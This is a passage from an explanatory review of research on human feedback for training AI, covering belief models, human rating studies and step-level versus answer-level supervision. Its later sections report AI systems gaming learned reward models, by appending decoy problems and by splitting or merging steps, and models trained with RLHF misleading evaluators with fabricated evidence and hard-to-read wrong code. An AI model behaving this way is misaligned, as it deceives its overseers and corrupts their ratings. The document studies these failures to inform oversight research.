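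The NumPy example is unambiguous. The system learns how bad a failure is, and how much Python plus a failure is worth, from logs that Hugh can't misread, so it can calculate the value of Python alone. If Hugh then values a silent log 0.5 above Python alone, and the system knows he thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed too, NumPy must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5.

The CUDA example leaves an ambiguity because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. If Hugh thinks both cases are equally likely, his choices show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Each could be worth 10, or a success without suppression could be worth 0 and a success with suppression 20. An AI that adopts the second pair of values will suppress messages every time, even though it has modelled Hugh's beliefs correctly.

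Lang and colleagues compared the two formulas in four simulated settings where standard RLHF learned the wrong policy. The belief-based formula led to the right policy in three of them. In one of those three, an ambiguity remained and they attributed the success to luck. They also constructed a case in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring Hugh's limited view.

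The system will never know Hugh's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. As with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, the multiplier can be large. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment, so the model is unrealistic for most of the work an AI would do.

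Rating smaller units might reduce the ambiguity, although this is again an inference from their results. The system could work out the value of NumPy because other logs showed what the rest of the job was worth, and rating each step separately would provide more evidence of that kind. Step ratings wouldn't help with CUDA as long as both kinds of success leave the same log.

### Seeing everything and missing the flaw

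Even if Hugh sees every command and every line of output, he may not understand them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to cover this, starting from the idea that a learning system should attribute Hugh's praise to what he thinks the AI did. If he praises a robot hand that is only in front of a ball because he thinks it has grasped the ball, the system should conclude that he likes grasping.

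They assume that Hugh cares about certain features of the AI's behaviour, such as whether its code works. Each feature has a true strength in any piece of behaviour and a strength that Hugh believes it has. If he puts a fixed value on each feature, then

rating = sum of (believed strength × value)

true return = sum of (true strength × value)

A *human belief model* consists of the features, their true and believed strengths, and any limits on what Hugh could value. The model is *complete* if, together with Hugh's ratings, it determines the true return of everything the AI might do. Completeness is guaranteed if Hugh rates examples varied enough that we can reproduce the true features of any possible behaviour by scaling and adding up the features he believes he saw in those examples.

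In a simple case, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her four ratings are enough to calculate how much she likes or dislikes each feature. Three ratings would be enough if the designers already knew that a child's liking for scary stories always equals her dislike of moral lessons, but the conclusions would then be only as reliable as that assumption.

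Lang and Forré use an example about computer code to show how a model can be incomplete. In the example, Hugh cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. He rates four blocks of code and notices no vulnerabilities, but one block contains one.

Suppose Hugh values validity at 5 and a vulnerability at −20. The flawed block looks valid to him, so he rates it 5, although it is worth −15. If a system models him as having seen the vulnerability, it will infer that he doesn't mind it, which is the mistake the AI made about the deleted customer records. If it models him as having missed the vulnerability, it will avoid this mistake, but his ratings give it no evidence of how he values vulnerabilities. Even a return function that rewards them would fit his ratings perfectly.

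If a fifth block is also valid but has a vulnerability that Hugh does notice, he rates it −15. Using the facts that he noticed the flaw and that validity is worth 5 to him, the system can calculate that a vulnerability is worth −20. It can then correct the rating of the block he misjudged from 5 to −15.

This result is attractive because Hugh only has to recognise each kind of flaw some of the time, not judge every action correctly. But the system must be able to detect the flaw on its own and determine whether Hugh recognised it.

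### Obtaining a belief model in practice

Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down an exact belief model, since nobody has a list of the features people care about. They prove that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and *covers* the true model, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can.

They tentatively propose building the substitute from a large AI model, using its internal activity in place of a list of features. This is plausible because other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns in such activity. But the model would have to be extremely capable. If people care whether a mathematical claim is true, the model must be able to determine whether it is, even when the claim is as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture.

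The system also needs a version of the AI model that misses whatever Hugh misses. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt might change the model's answers without changing its internal activity, and they cite evidence that a model's internal activity can sometimes reveal the truth even when its answer is false. An earlier version might have different blind spots from Hugh's, so it could miss something obvious to him and still detect the vulnerability he missed.

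For early research, Lang and Forré recommend situations in which Hugh lacks information that no amount of skill could make up for. Researchers could then use the same AI model to stand in for his beliefs by showing it only what he saw. That would be a sensible test, but it leaves out an overseer who sees everything and fails to understand it. Lang and Forré describe the whole proposal as preliminary, and their paper contains theory and suggestions for experiments but no experimental results.

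The proofs don't address whether atomic actions would help, but their code example already involves small, fully visible pieces of work. Their condition for completeness suggests that making the pieces smaller could help or harm. Reading one line at a time might help Hugh notice a password written into the code, and the system could learn from his reaction how much he minds such flaws. Other vulnerabilities exist only in combination, such as an open port and an account with a default password. If Hugh rates only single lines, he will never see that kind of vulnerability, and the system can't learn from his ratings how much he minds it. He would have to rate some larger pieces of code too.

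### Options the overseer never noticed

A person can also understand everything they look at and still overlook a better option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells a cheap packet with dull packaging and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If the robot assumes she saw both, it concludes she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

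The *choice set* is the set of options the person considered, and the robot needs it to turn the weights in the Boltzmann formula into probabilities.

Suppose the dull packet is worth 3 to the shopper and the flashy one 1. With β = 1, she would buy the flashy packet only 12% of the time if she saw both. Because she sees only the flashy one, she buys it every time. A robot that assumes she saw both becomes more certain of the wrong preference with each purchase.

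Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mistake a robot can make about which options a person is choosing from, using a simulated person who demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. They also proved that the mistakes cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from the real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and if the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few.

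Losses were worst when the person had overlooked the best option, the robot assumed they had considered it, and the robot was also unaware of some options they had considered. These losses could be ten times as large as the largest from milder mistakes. In extreme cases, the robot can conclude that the person wants the opposite of what they do want.

A small, natural misunderstanding can cause harm. In one simulation, the person took the word "goal" to mean that every route had to end there, so they never considered a route that avoided lava altogether and demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that they had considered the safer route and rejected it, and it earned 0.666 fewer units of reward than a robot that knew which routes they had considered.

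Choosing a packet of peanuts is already a very small action, so making the action smaller doesn't prevent this mistake. The robot can avoid it by holding up both packets and asking which is better, because then it knows exactly what the shopper is comparing. Asking an overseer to compare two proposed commands side by side has the same advantage, and so does asking them to compare two finished projects.

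Rating one command by itself is less safe, depending on what "good" means. Hugh can rate whether a command is good in itself without knowing the alternatives, but to rate its advantage, he has to compare it with what the AI would otherwise do. He may then approve a risky command because he has never heard of the safer one. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect its mistake when a person chooses something it had assumed was impossible. Hugh's approval would give no such warning, because the AI already expected that he might approve the risky command.

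## Studies of how people rate single actions

The proofs about Hugh assume that he rates actions in a particular way. Several groups of researchers have studied how real people rate actions, mostly by asking them to train a virtual dog or judge a vehicle's route across a grid. The ratings usually made sense, but a learning system would often misinterpret them.

### Ratings that already include the future

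In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an AI in which a person watches it act and gives positive or negative feedback. Like Christiano's Arthur, the AI learns to predict this feedback and takes the action it predicts will be rated highest. It ignores any feedback it might earn later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the original TAMER as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

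*Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains why a system can work well using only the immediate feedback on each action. People who watch an action have some idea of where it leads, so their feedback already reflects whether it is good in the long term. A system that also added up later feedback would count the future more than once. Suppose three steps lead to a prize worth 10, and a trainer who looks ahead rates each step 10. A system that added up the ratings would value this route at 30. It would value a six-step route to the same prize at 60, so it would choose the longer route.

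TAMER needs trainers who consider an action's later effects when they rate it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested TAMER in a simulated grid with artificial feedback. It did badly when the feedback was only the reward for the current step, while two other methods still worked. Conversely, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that when researchers treated people's feedback as a reward to be collected, the AI often went round in circles to collect more.

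This is indirect evidence that people rate an action by its Q and not by its reward alone. If so, people who rate a small action are also forecasting what will follow it, even when nobody asks them to.

### The same action, rated differently

TAMER also needs the rating of an action to stay the same as the AI improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The experimenters told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it but took a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

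After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, which stood for punishment, and 50, which stood for praise and treats. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the roundabout route, so all participants saw the same first step. They rated it as follows:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
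| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. The difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the alright dog and the good dog was not. Individual ratings varied a lot, and MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many people took part.

They conclude that feedback resembles advantage, since it depends on what the learner would otherwise do. Suppose the three routes are worth 1, 5 and 8. The middle route has an advantage of 5 − 1 = 4 for a dog that normally takes the worst route, and 5 − 8 = −3 for a dog that normally takes the best. It is therefore sensible for a trainer to reward the middle route early on and punish it once the dog has learned the best one.

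But the ratings match the advantages only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, and participants gave it the lowest average rating. Perhaps they were punishing it for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), around this idea. TAMER treats each rating as an example of how good the action is, whereas in COACH any positive rating makes the action more likely and any negative rating makes it less likely. They compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot that had to react to a ball and a cylinder.

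In one test, a researcher gave a robot running TAMER many rewards in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the researcher gave it a single reward. That reward made the robot move forward, because it was smaller than the earlier burst and TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still until moving forward looked better. COACH doesn't have this problem. It learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three that didn't build on earlier lessons. Because the trainer was a researcher, these results are weak evidence of how ordinary users would do.

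When actions are as small as the robot's, people aren't really rating single actions. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and people usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. By then the robot has taken between 6 and 24 more actions, so the software has to estimate which actions a rating refers to. COACH applied feedback to the action six steps earlier, while TAMER spread it over the whole interval.

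### Praise as a message

Someone who praises a dog may want to give it a reason to repeat the action, or may just want to tell it that the action was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found a way to tell these motives apart in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right. A garden filled the other four tiles.

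Suppose a teacher gives 1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the garden as correct. A dog that takes the teacher's praise as information learns the route. A dog that wants as much praise as possible finds something better to do. Starting from the tile just above the start, it can:

1. go up, for 1
2. go right, for 1, which brings it next to the house
3. go down into the garden, for −1
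4. go left, back onto the path, for 1

The dog is now back where it began, has gained 2, and can repeat the loop. Entering the house would earn 1 but end the day's training. If the day lasts ten steps, walking straight home earns 4, while circling once first takes eight steps in total and earns 6. With no time limit, the dog never goes home.

A teacher who thought of praise as an incentive would avoid creating such a loop, or remove it by praising less along the way or punishing steps in the garden more. Ho and colleagues asked 40 people to rate 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog, and later excluded one person. They also asked which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would enjoy overall. Of the remaining 39 people, 36 gave ratings that contained at least one loop that a dog would enjoy overall, by this measure. A second group of 80 gave similar results, whether the feedback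 was physical, such as treats and shocks, or verbal.

The ratings in the first group fell mostly into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. So people with the same instructions, judging the same nine tiles, used "good" to mean either "this is the right move" or "this is allowed". Under the second meaning, a dog could keep earning praise by pacing back and forth on the path.

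A further experiment tested whether people stop praising each step once a dog has learned the route. In it, 37 people trained a dog that the experimenters had programmed to improve over several days, and on the last day it walked a loop through the garden. The ratings for that loop still added up to 0.67 on average, on a scale where the best single rating was 1. When another 41 people saw seven days of perfect performance before the loop, the total was no longer clearly above zero, though they still praised the intermediate steps.

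In the last experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each, two with virtual dogs and one with virtual children. Some learners tried to work out what the teacher meant, and others tried to collect as much reward as possible. People easily taught the first kind. They got the second kind to stay on the path but often couldn't get it to finish, because it found the loops. A simulated teacher that saved most of the reward for the house could teach every learner, so the task was possible.

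In both dog versions, participants showed little sign of cutting back their praise when a learner exploited it. In the first, they even gave slightly more praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were among the best at exploiting it. Participants had ten training days and could see the dog going in circles, yet they mostly carried on as before. This bears directly on Christiano's expectation that an overseer will notice and correct errors as they appear.

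None of this makes them irrational. They were giving clear instructions to a learner that took them for wages.

### Preferences that track regret

When people compare two short clips of behaviour, the standard model of RLHF assumes that they prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning the value lost by not taking the best available action:

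regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [value of the best action − value of the action taken]

P(A over B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

These values are Q values, which assume the best possible behaviour afterwards, and σ is the same function as in the standard model. Suppose a vehicle gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 split. But each step away wastes two moves, one to go and one to come back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

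In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The clip of the car about to crash rates higher under the standard model, because only the scrape has done any damage so far.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Mechanical Turk a delivery game. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for each move. The researchers then asked people which clips they preferred. The regret model predicted their choices better, and reward functions learned with it led to better driving.

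This helps the proposal in one way, because it suggests that people can recognise good decisions before the results arrive, at least in a game where they can see every sheep. But Knox and colleagues point out that their model assumes people have this ability, and that this will be less true where they lack expertise.

The regret model doesn't quite fit the dog study either. Regret compares an action with the best one available, so the learner's past behavior shouldn't affect the rating, but it strongly affected how MacGlashan and colleagues' participants rated actions. The difference may come from the task, since those participants were training a dog, while people in the regret study were choosing between clips.

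Knox and colleagues also prove that even a perfectly rational rater can reveal too little about which decision is better if they judge each action by its immediate reward. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10, and the alternative is to do nothing. A rater who sees single outcomes will prefer a win to nothing and nothing to a loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. A rater who judged by regret would prefer the better decision however the gamble turned out, so their preferences would show whether the gamble was worth taking.

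### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret and the learning system is built to assume they judge by reward, the system learns advantages and uses them as rewards. Advantage here is measured against the best possible action, so it is the negative of regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out how much harm this does.

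There is no harm if the advantages are exact. The best action in each situation has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so repeating a loop of actions can't produce a positive total. An AI that maximizes its total advantage therefore takes the best action each time.

Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in advantage. If a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, the system might learn 1.5 and −0.5, which explain people's choices equally well. A step away and back then adds up to 1, so an AI that treats these numbers as rewards will go back and forth forever. If the system learns −1 and −3, every loop has a negative total, so the AI tries to end the task. That is fine for a delivery but bad for a job that should never end, such as a patrol.

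Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids, using preferences generated by the regret formula rather than by people. They compared an AI that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that always took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Mistakenly treating the numbers as rewards is therefore often harmless, which may explain why methods based on the standard assumption have worked so well.

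One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, when there is nothing left to gain or lose. This brings the numbers close to the right level but not exactly to it, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing the task still often appears. A simpler remedy, which TAMER uses, is to take the action with the highest number and not plan ahead. Knox and colleagues observe that chatbot training already does something similar, because it treats each reply as a separate task. Nobody has given a good justification for treating replies this way, but it happens to be right if people judge by regret.

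### Changing what people mean by their ratings

If people don't rate actions the way a system assumes, designers could try to change how people rate them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a version of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the first experiment, they showed 39 people the total reward of each clip, 43 people its regret, and 42 people neither. Each person compared between 35 and 50 pairs of clips. People's choices moved significantly towards the number they were shown, although nobody had told them to use it.

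That experiment required the true rewards, which designers wouldn't have in practice. In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to judge by total reward and ten to judge by regret, while ten more had no such training. Both kinds of training moved people's choices in the intended direction, but the learned reward functions improved reliably only for the regret group. A system that made the standard assumption, that people judge by total reward, still learned comparatively poorly from the people trained to fit it.

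They then trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different one, about a spaceship. Training in total reward carried over, but training in regret didn't. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained people were already closer to the regret model than the trained ones were to the total-reward model, so regret training also had less room to improve their ratings. Rewording the question, the easiest method, had a significant effect only in some settings.

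A rating depends partly on the screen and the instructions, even when the person's goals stay fixed, and it may also depend on what the person thinks the rating is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. These effects make the proposal more practical, because designers can ask for the kind of rating they need. But they have to check that they got it instead of assuming that the rater is rational.

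### How much noise, and what people believe

Even a system that interprets the question correctly needs an estimate of how reliable the answers are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues argue for measuring the rationality parameter β separately for each type of feedback, since demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. They supported this with simulations and a study of real people. They also found that overestimating people's rationality can seriously harm reward learning.

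In the tea and coffee example, a person with a β of 0.5 who prefers tea still picks coffee 38% of the time. If the system assumes a β of 5, a single cup of coffee multiplies by about 148 the odds that coffee, rather than tea, is better by 1. With the correct β, it would multiply those odds by only 1.6. Assuming that people rate small actions rationally means choosing a high β in advance, so if the assumption is wrong, the error is in the more harmful direction, toward overconfidence.

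β still can't represent a false belief. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start from the idea that a person's actions may be nearly optimal for the world as they imagine it. Someone who steers a spacecraft badly may be steering well for weaker gravity. Their system estimates how the person thinks the controls work, then uses that estimate to infer what the person is trying to do. In simulations and a study with 12 people, this gave a more accurate picture of people's intentions than assuming that they understood the controls.

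A player who reasons well about an action as small as firing a thruster can still choose badly because of a false belief about the game's physics. This is also the most hopeful result for an AI that knows more than its overseer, because the system used its better knowledge of the controls to interpret the player correctly. But a player can be wrong about only a few facts of game physics, while an overseer of a large software project could have thousands of false beliefs, many of which would never show up in the actions a system had already seen.

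### From a nine-tile garden to an AI overseer

Short laboratory tasks are good for finding out what people mean by a rating, because the experimenters set the goal and can calculate the right answer. For the results to be meaningful, participants also have to understand the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the rewards, let them practise, and dropped people who failed a test of comprehension or attention. This removes most of the gap in what participants know about the task. A low error rate in such a task would support the claim that people reason well about small actions, but it couldn't show that they know what an unfamiliar action will do.

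The confusion over what a rating means seems likely to carry over to more serious work. People rated progress, permission and good decisions even when the whole world was visible on one screen, and a harder task gives them no obvious reason to start rating immediate reward instead. The sizes of the effects may not carry over. Unlike online volunteers, professional raters have detailed instructions and months of practice, and they might learn to withhold praise from an AI that was going in circles.

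The missing experiment would give raters a short, easy action with a harmful consequence that the AI knows about and they don't. It could vary the size of the action separately from what the raters know. If raters made fewer errors on smaller actions while still not knowing about the consequence, that would be evidence for the proposal. The dog studies can't provide this evidence because everyone could see where the garden was.

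## Training on ratings of single steps and single answers

Experiments that train language models on ratings are closer to real oversight than the dog studies. Raters could check everything in some of these experiments but not in others. School mathematics is the most favorable case for the proposal, because a line of working is short and a competent person can tell whether it is right without predicting what it will lead to.

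### Marking each line of working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared process supervision with outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. A language model wrote out its working.

To collect step ratings, the researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it said something incorrect, or if it had to be undone to reach the right answer. The researchers labelled every step before the marked one correct, and the marked step and all later ones incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

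The second half of that definition requires a forecast, but the forecast is easy when the solution is about six lines long and annotators can compare it with a correct reference solution. Before they started, the reference solution also gave the annotators most of the knowledge they lacked.

Uesato and colleagues then trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts the labels and so can rate solutions no person has seen. They trained another reward model only on whether the final answer was right. They measured how often each system got the answer wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. A model trained on final answers correctly gave 12 masks for two days, but wrote in its working that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

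Each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose among them, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model:

| How the system learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copied worked solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
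| Copied worked solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Copied worked solutions, then trained on predicted step ratings | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Copied worked solutions, then trained on the answer-trained reward model's ratings | Answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

With the same method of choosing answers, training on steps only slightly changed the number of wrong answers, but it reduced bad reasoning behind right ones. When the system could decline the 30% of questions whose answers the step-trained reward model rated lowest, its rate of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

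The system trained on predicted step ratings is the closest of these to Christiano's Arthur. At each point it proposed 96 next steps and took the one with the highest predicted rating. The model then learned to imitate the results. It did very well, but no better than the last system in the table, whose reward model was trained without step labels.

Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The reward model trained on final answers matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising correct steps was apparently easier for the model than calculating the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad behaviour in other work can help produce a highly rated result, whereas a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer.

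Even when checking a few lines of arithmetic, the raters were not very consistent. Two people checked each solution for wrong steps. For the system that copied worked solutions and chose its answers with the step-trained reward model, at least one of them found a mistake in 6.5% of the solutions, but both did in only 0.5%. Serious mistakes were rare, so this only slightly weakens premise 1, the claim that people judge simple things almost perfectly.

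About six months later, a team at OpenAI that included Hunter Lightman published a similar comparison on MATH, a collection of harder problems. They gathered about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes how the team generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one each reward model rated highest. The step-trained reward model did better however many solutions there were, and its lead grew as the number increased. Its top-rated solutions were correct for 78% of a representative sample of the test problems.

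That growing lead is encouraging, because a wider search is more likely to find a solution that the reward model badly overrates. But choosing among finished solutions is a weaker test of a reward model than training, because training can teach the AI to produce overrated solutions. OpenAI described process supervision as a safer method that also performed better, but said it was unknown whether this would hold outside mathematics.

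### Why developers went back to final answers

Rating single steps didn't hold up as well as OpenAI hoped, even in mathematics. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely with fixed rules for checking the final answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI projects developed, gives DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning step-rating models early in the work. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also found that using a learned model to rate the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The reward model then needs retraining, which complicates the rest of the training process.

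Defining a step is the same problem as deciding how small "atomic" should be. Steps are also hard to judge, which contradicts premise 2, the claim that judging a single action is simple. The remaining complaint, about the learned imitation of the overseer, applies to more than steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same problem with a reward model that rated whole responses for helpfulness. The AI learned to write responses that the reward model rated highly but that didn't match what people wanted, and its performance on complex reasoning could get worse.

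Cost was another obstacle. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that human step labels are of high quality but very expensive, so many researchers have tried to automate them. A common method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then scores the step by the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If a step contains a slip but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in six of ten attempts, the step scores 0.6. A sound step in a very hard problem might score only 0.1, because just one attempt in ten reaches the right answer.

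Those labels measure something closer to Q, the value of what follows, than to whether the step is correct. *R-PRM* (2025) says that the labels inevitably contain bias and noise, and that good step labels remain scarce. Adding a language model as a second judge reduces the noise. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-rating models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that they do worse than general language models asked to criticise each step.

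*ScalePRM* (2025) found three ways that AI systems exploited learned ratings of mathematical solutions when trained on them. In one, the AI added another problem to the end of its solution, and the reward model evaluated that problem instead of the real one. The AI earned perfect scores in training while its test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The other two exploits changed the size of the steps. When part of the reward depended on the average step score, the AI divided simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three good steps and one bad one averages 75%, but if the AI splits the three good steps into eleven, the average rises to 92%. Under a different formula, which divided the number of correct steps by the total, the AI put its whole solution into a single step, which could score one out of one.

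This is awkward for a proposal that leaves the size of an action open, because in these experiments the AI in training set the size to whatever earned the most reward. Designers can fix where each step begins and ends, or penalise the tricks once they notice them. *ScalePRM* did eventually get better results in competition-level mathematics by training a system on learned ratings than by training on known correct answers, so the failures don't show that such ratings are useless.

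*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in training AI systems to write critiques similar to human-written ones. At first, the reward depended on how many of the human points a critique covered, and the AI learned to produce far too many criticisms. With a stricter measure and longer training, it kept repeating the same criticism. Its reward for the critiques went up while its reward for reaching the right verdict went down. The researchers then instructed the scoring system to check for repetition first.

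*VeriGate* (2026) concludes that relying on step-rating models as the main source of reward is problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prefers checks that an ordinary program can run, because a learned judge of steps brings back the weaknesses that fixed checks had removed from judging outcomes. It also points out that when an AI acts in the world instead of doing mathematics, the correctness of a single action isn't clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. An overseer who was supposed to judge the action in advance then has to wait for results again.

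Research on step ratings has therefore mostly dealt with tasks whose steps are easiest to check. *PRO-Step* (2026) still describes it as concentrated on formal reasoning, where a rater can judge a step by logic alone. When an AI answers questions by searching documents, a rater must also check whether the retrieved passages support the step.

Rewarding final answers also has a weakness, as the face-mask problem showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that if a grader looks only at the answer, careful deduction earns the same reward as a guess with invented working. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this kind of training encourages AI systems to guess an answer and then check it, even where the question calls for a derivation, though nobody has yet tested this with a controlled experiment. The paper recommends penalising bad working during training.

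So developers still use step scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several methods that combine the two sources of reward, such as adding step scores to the results of software tests. The step scores can help an AI find a good solution, and the tests limit how much it gains by fooling the step-rater.

### When the raters couldn't check the answer

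Wrong answers that look right are a bigger problem when nobody has a reference solution. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on imitations of human ratings, then asked real people to judge the models' whole answers rather than single steps.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers with relevant experience, many of them teachers, writers or editors. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

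For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from general comparisons of chatbot responses, and the other from people's ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They then compared evaluators' judgements of 250 questions per task before and after training:

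| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of these cases. In the worst one, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

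The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the wrong programs now passed all three to five tests that an evaluator typically wrote, while before training they tended to fail the first one. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing fabricated evidence.

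Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the flawed ratings caused the problem, not training itself.

### A dispute over the setup

It is unclear whether this happens in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, which didn't contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions.

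When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with rewards based on general comparisons, reward rose but accuracy didn't, as originally reported. They also found that about 98% of the trained model's choices were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The model couldn't work out the answer, so it guessed and made up support for the guess.

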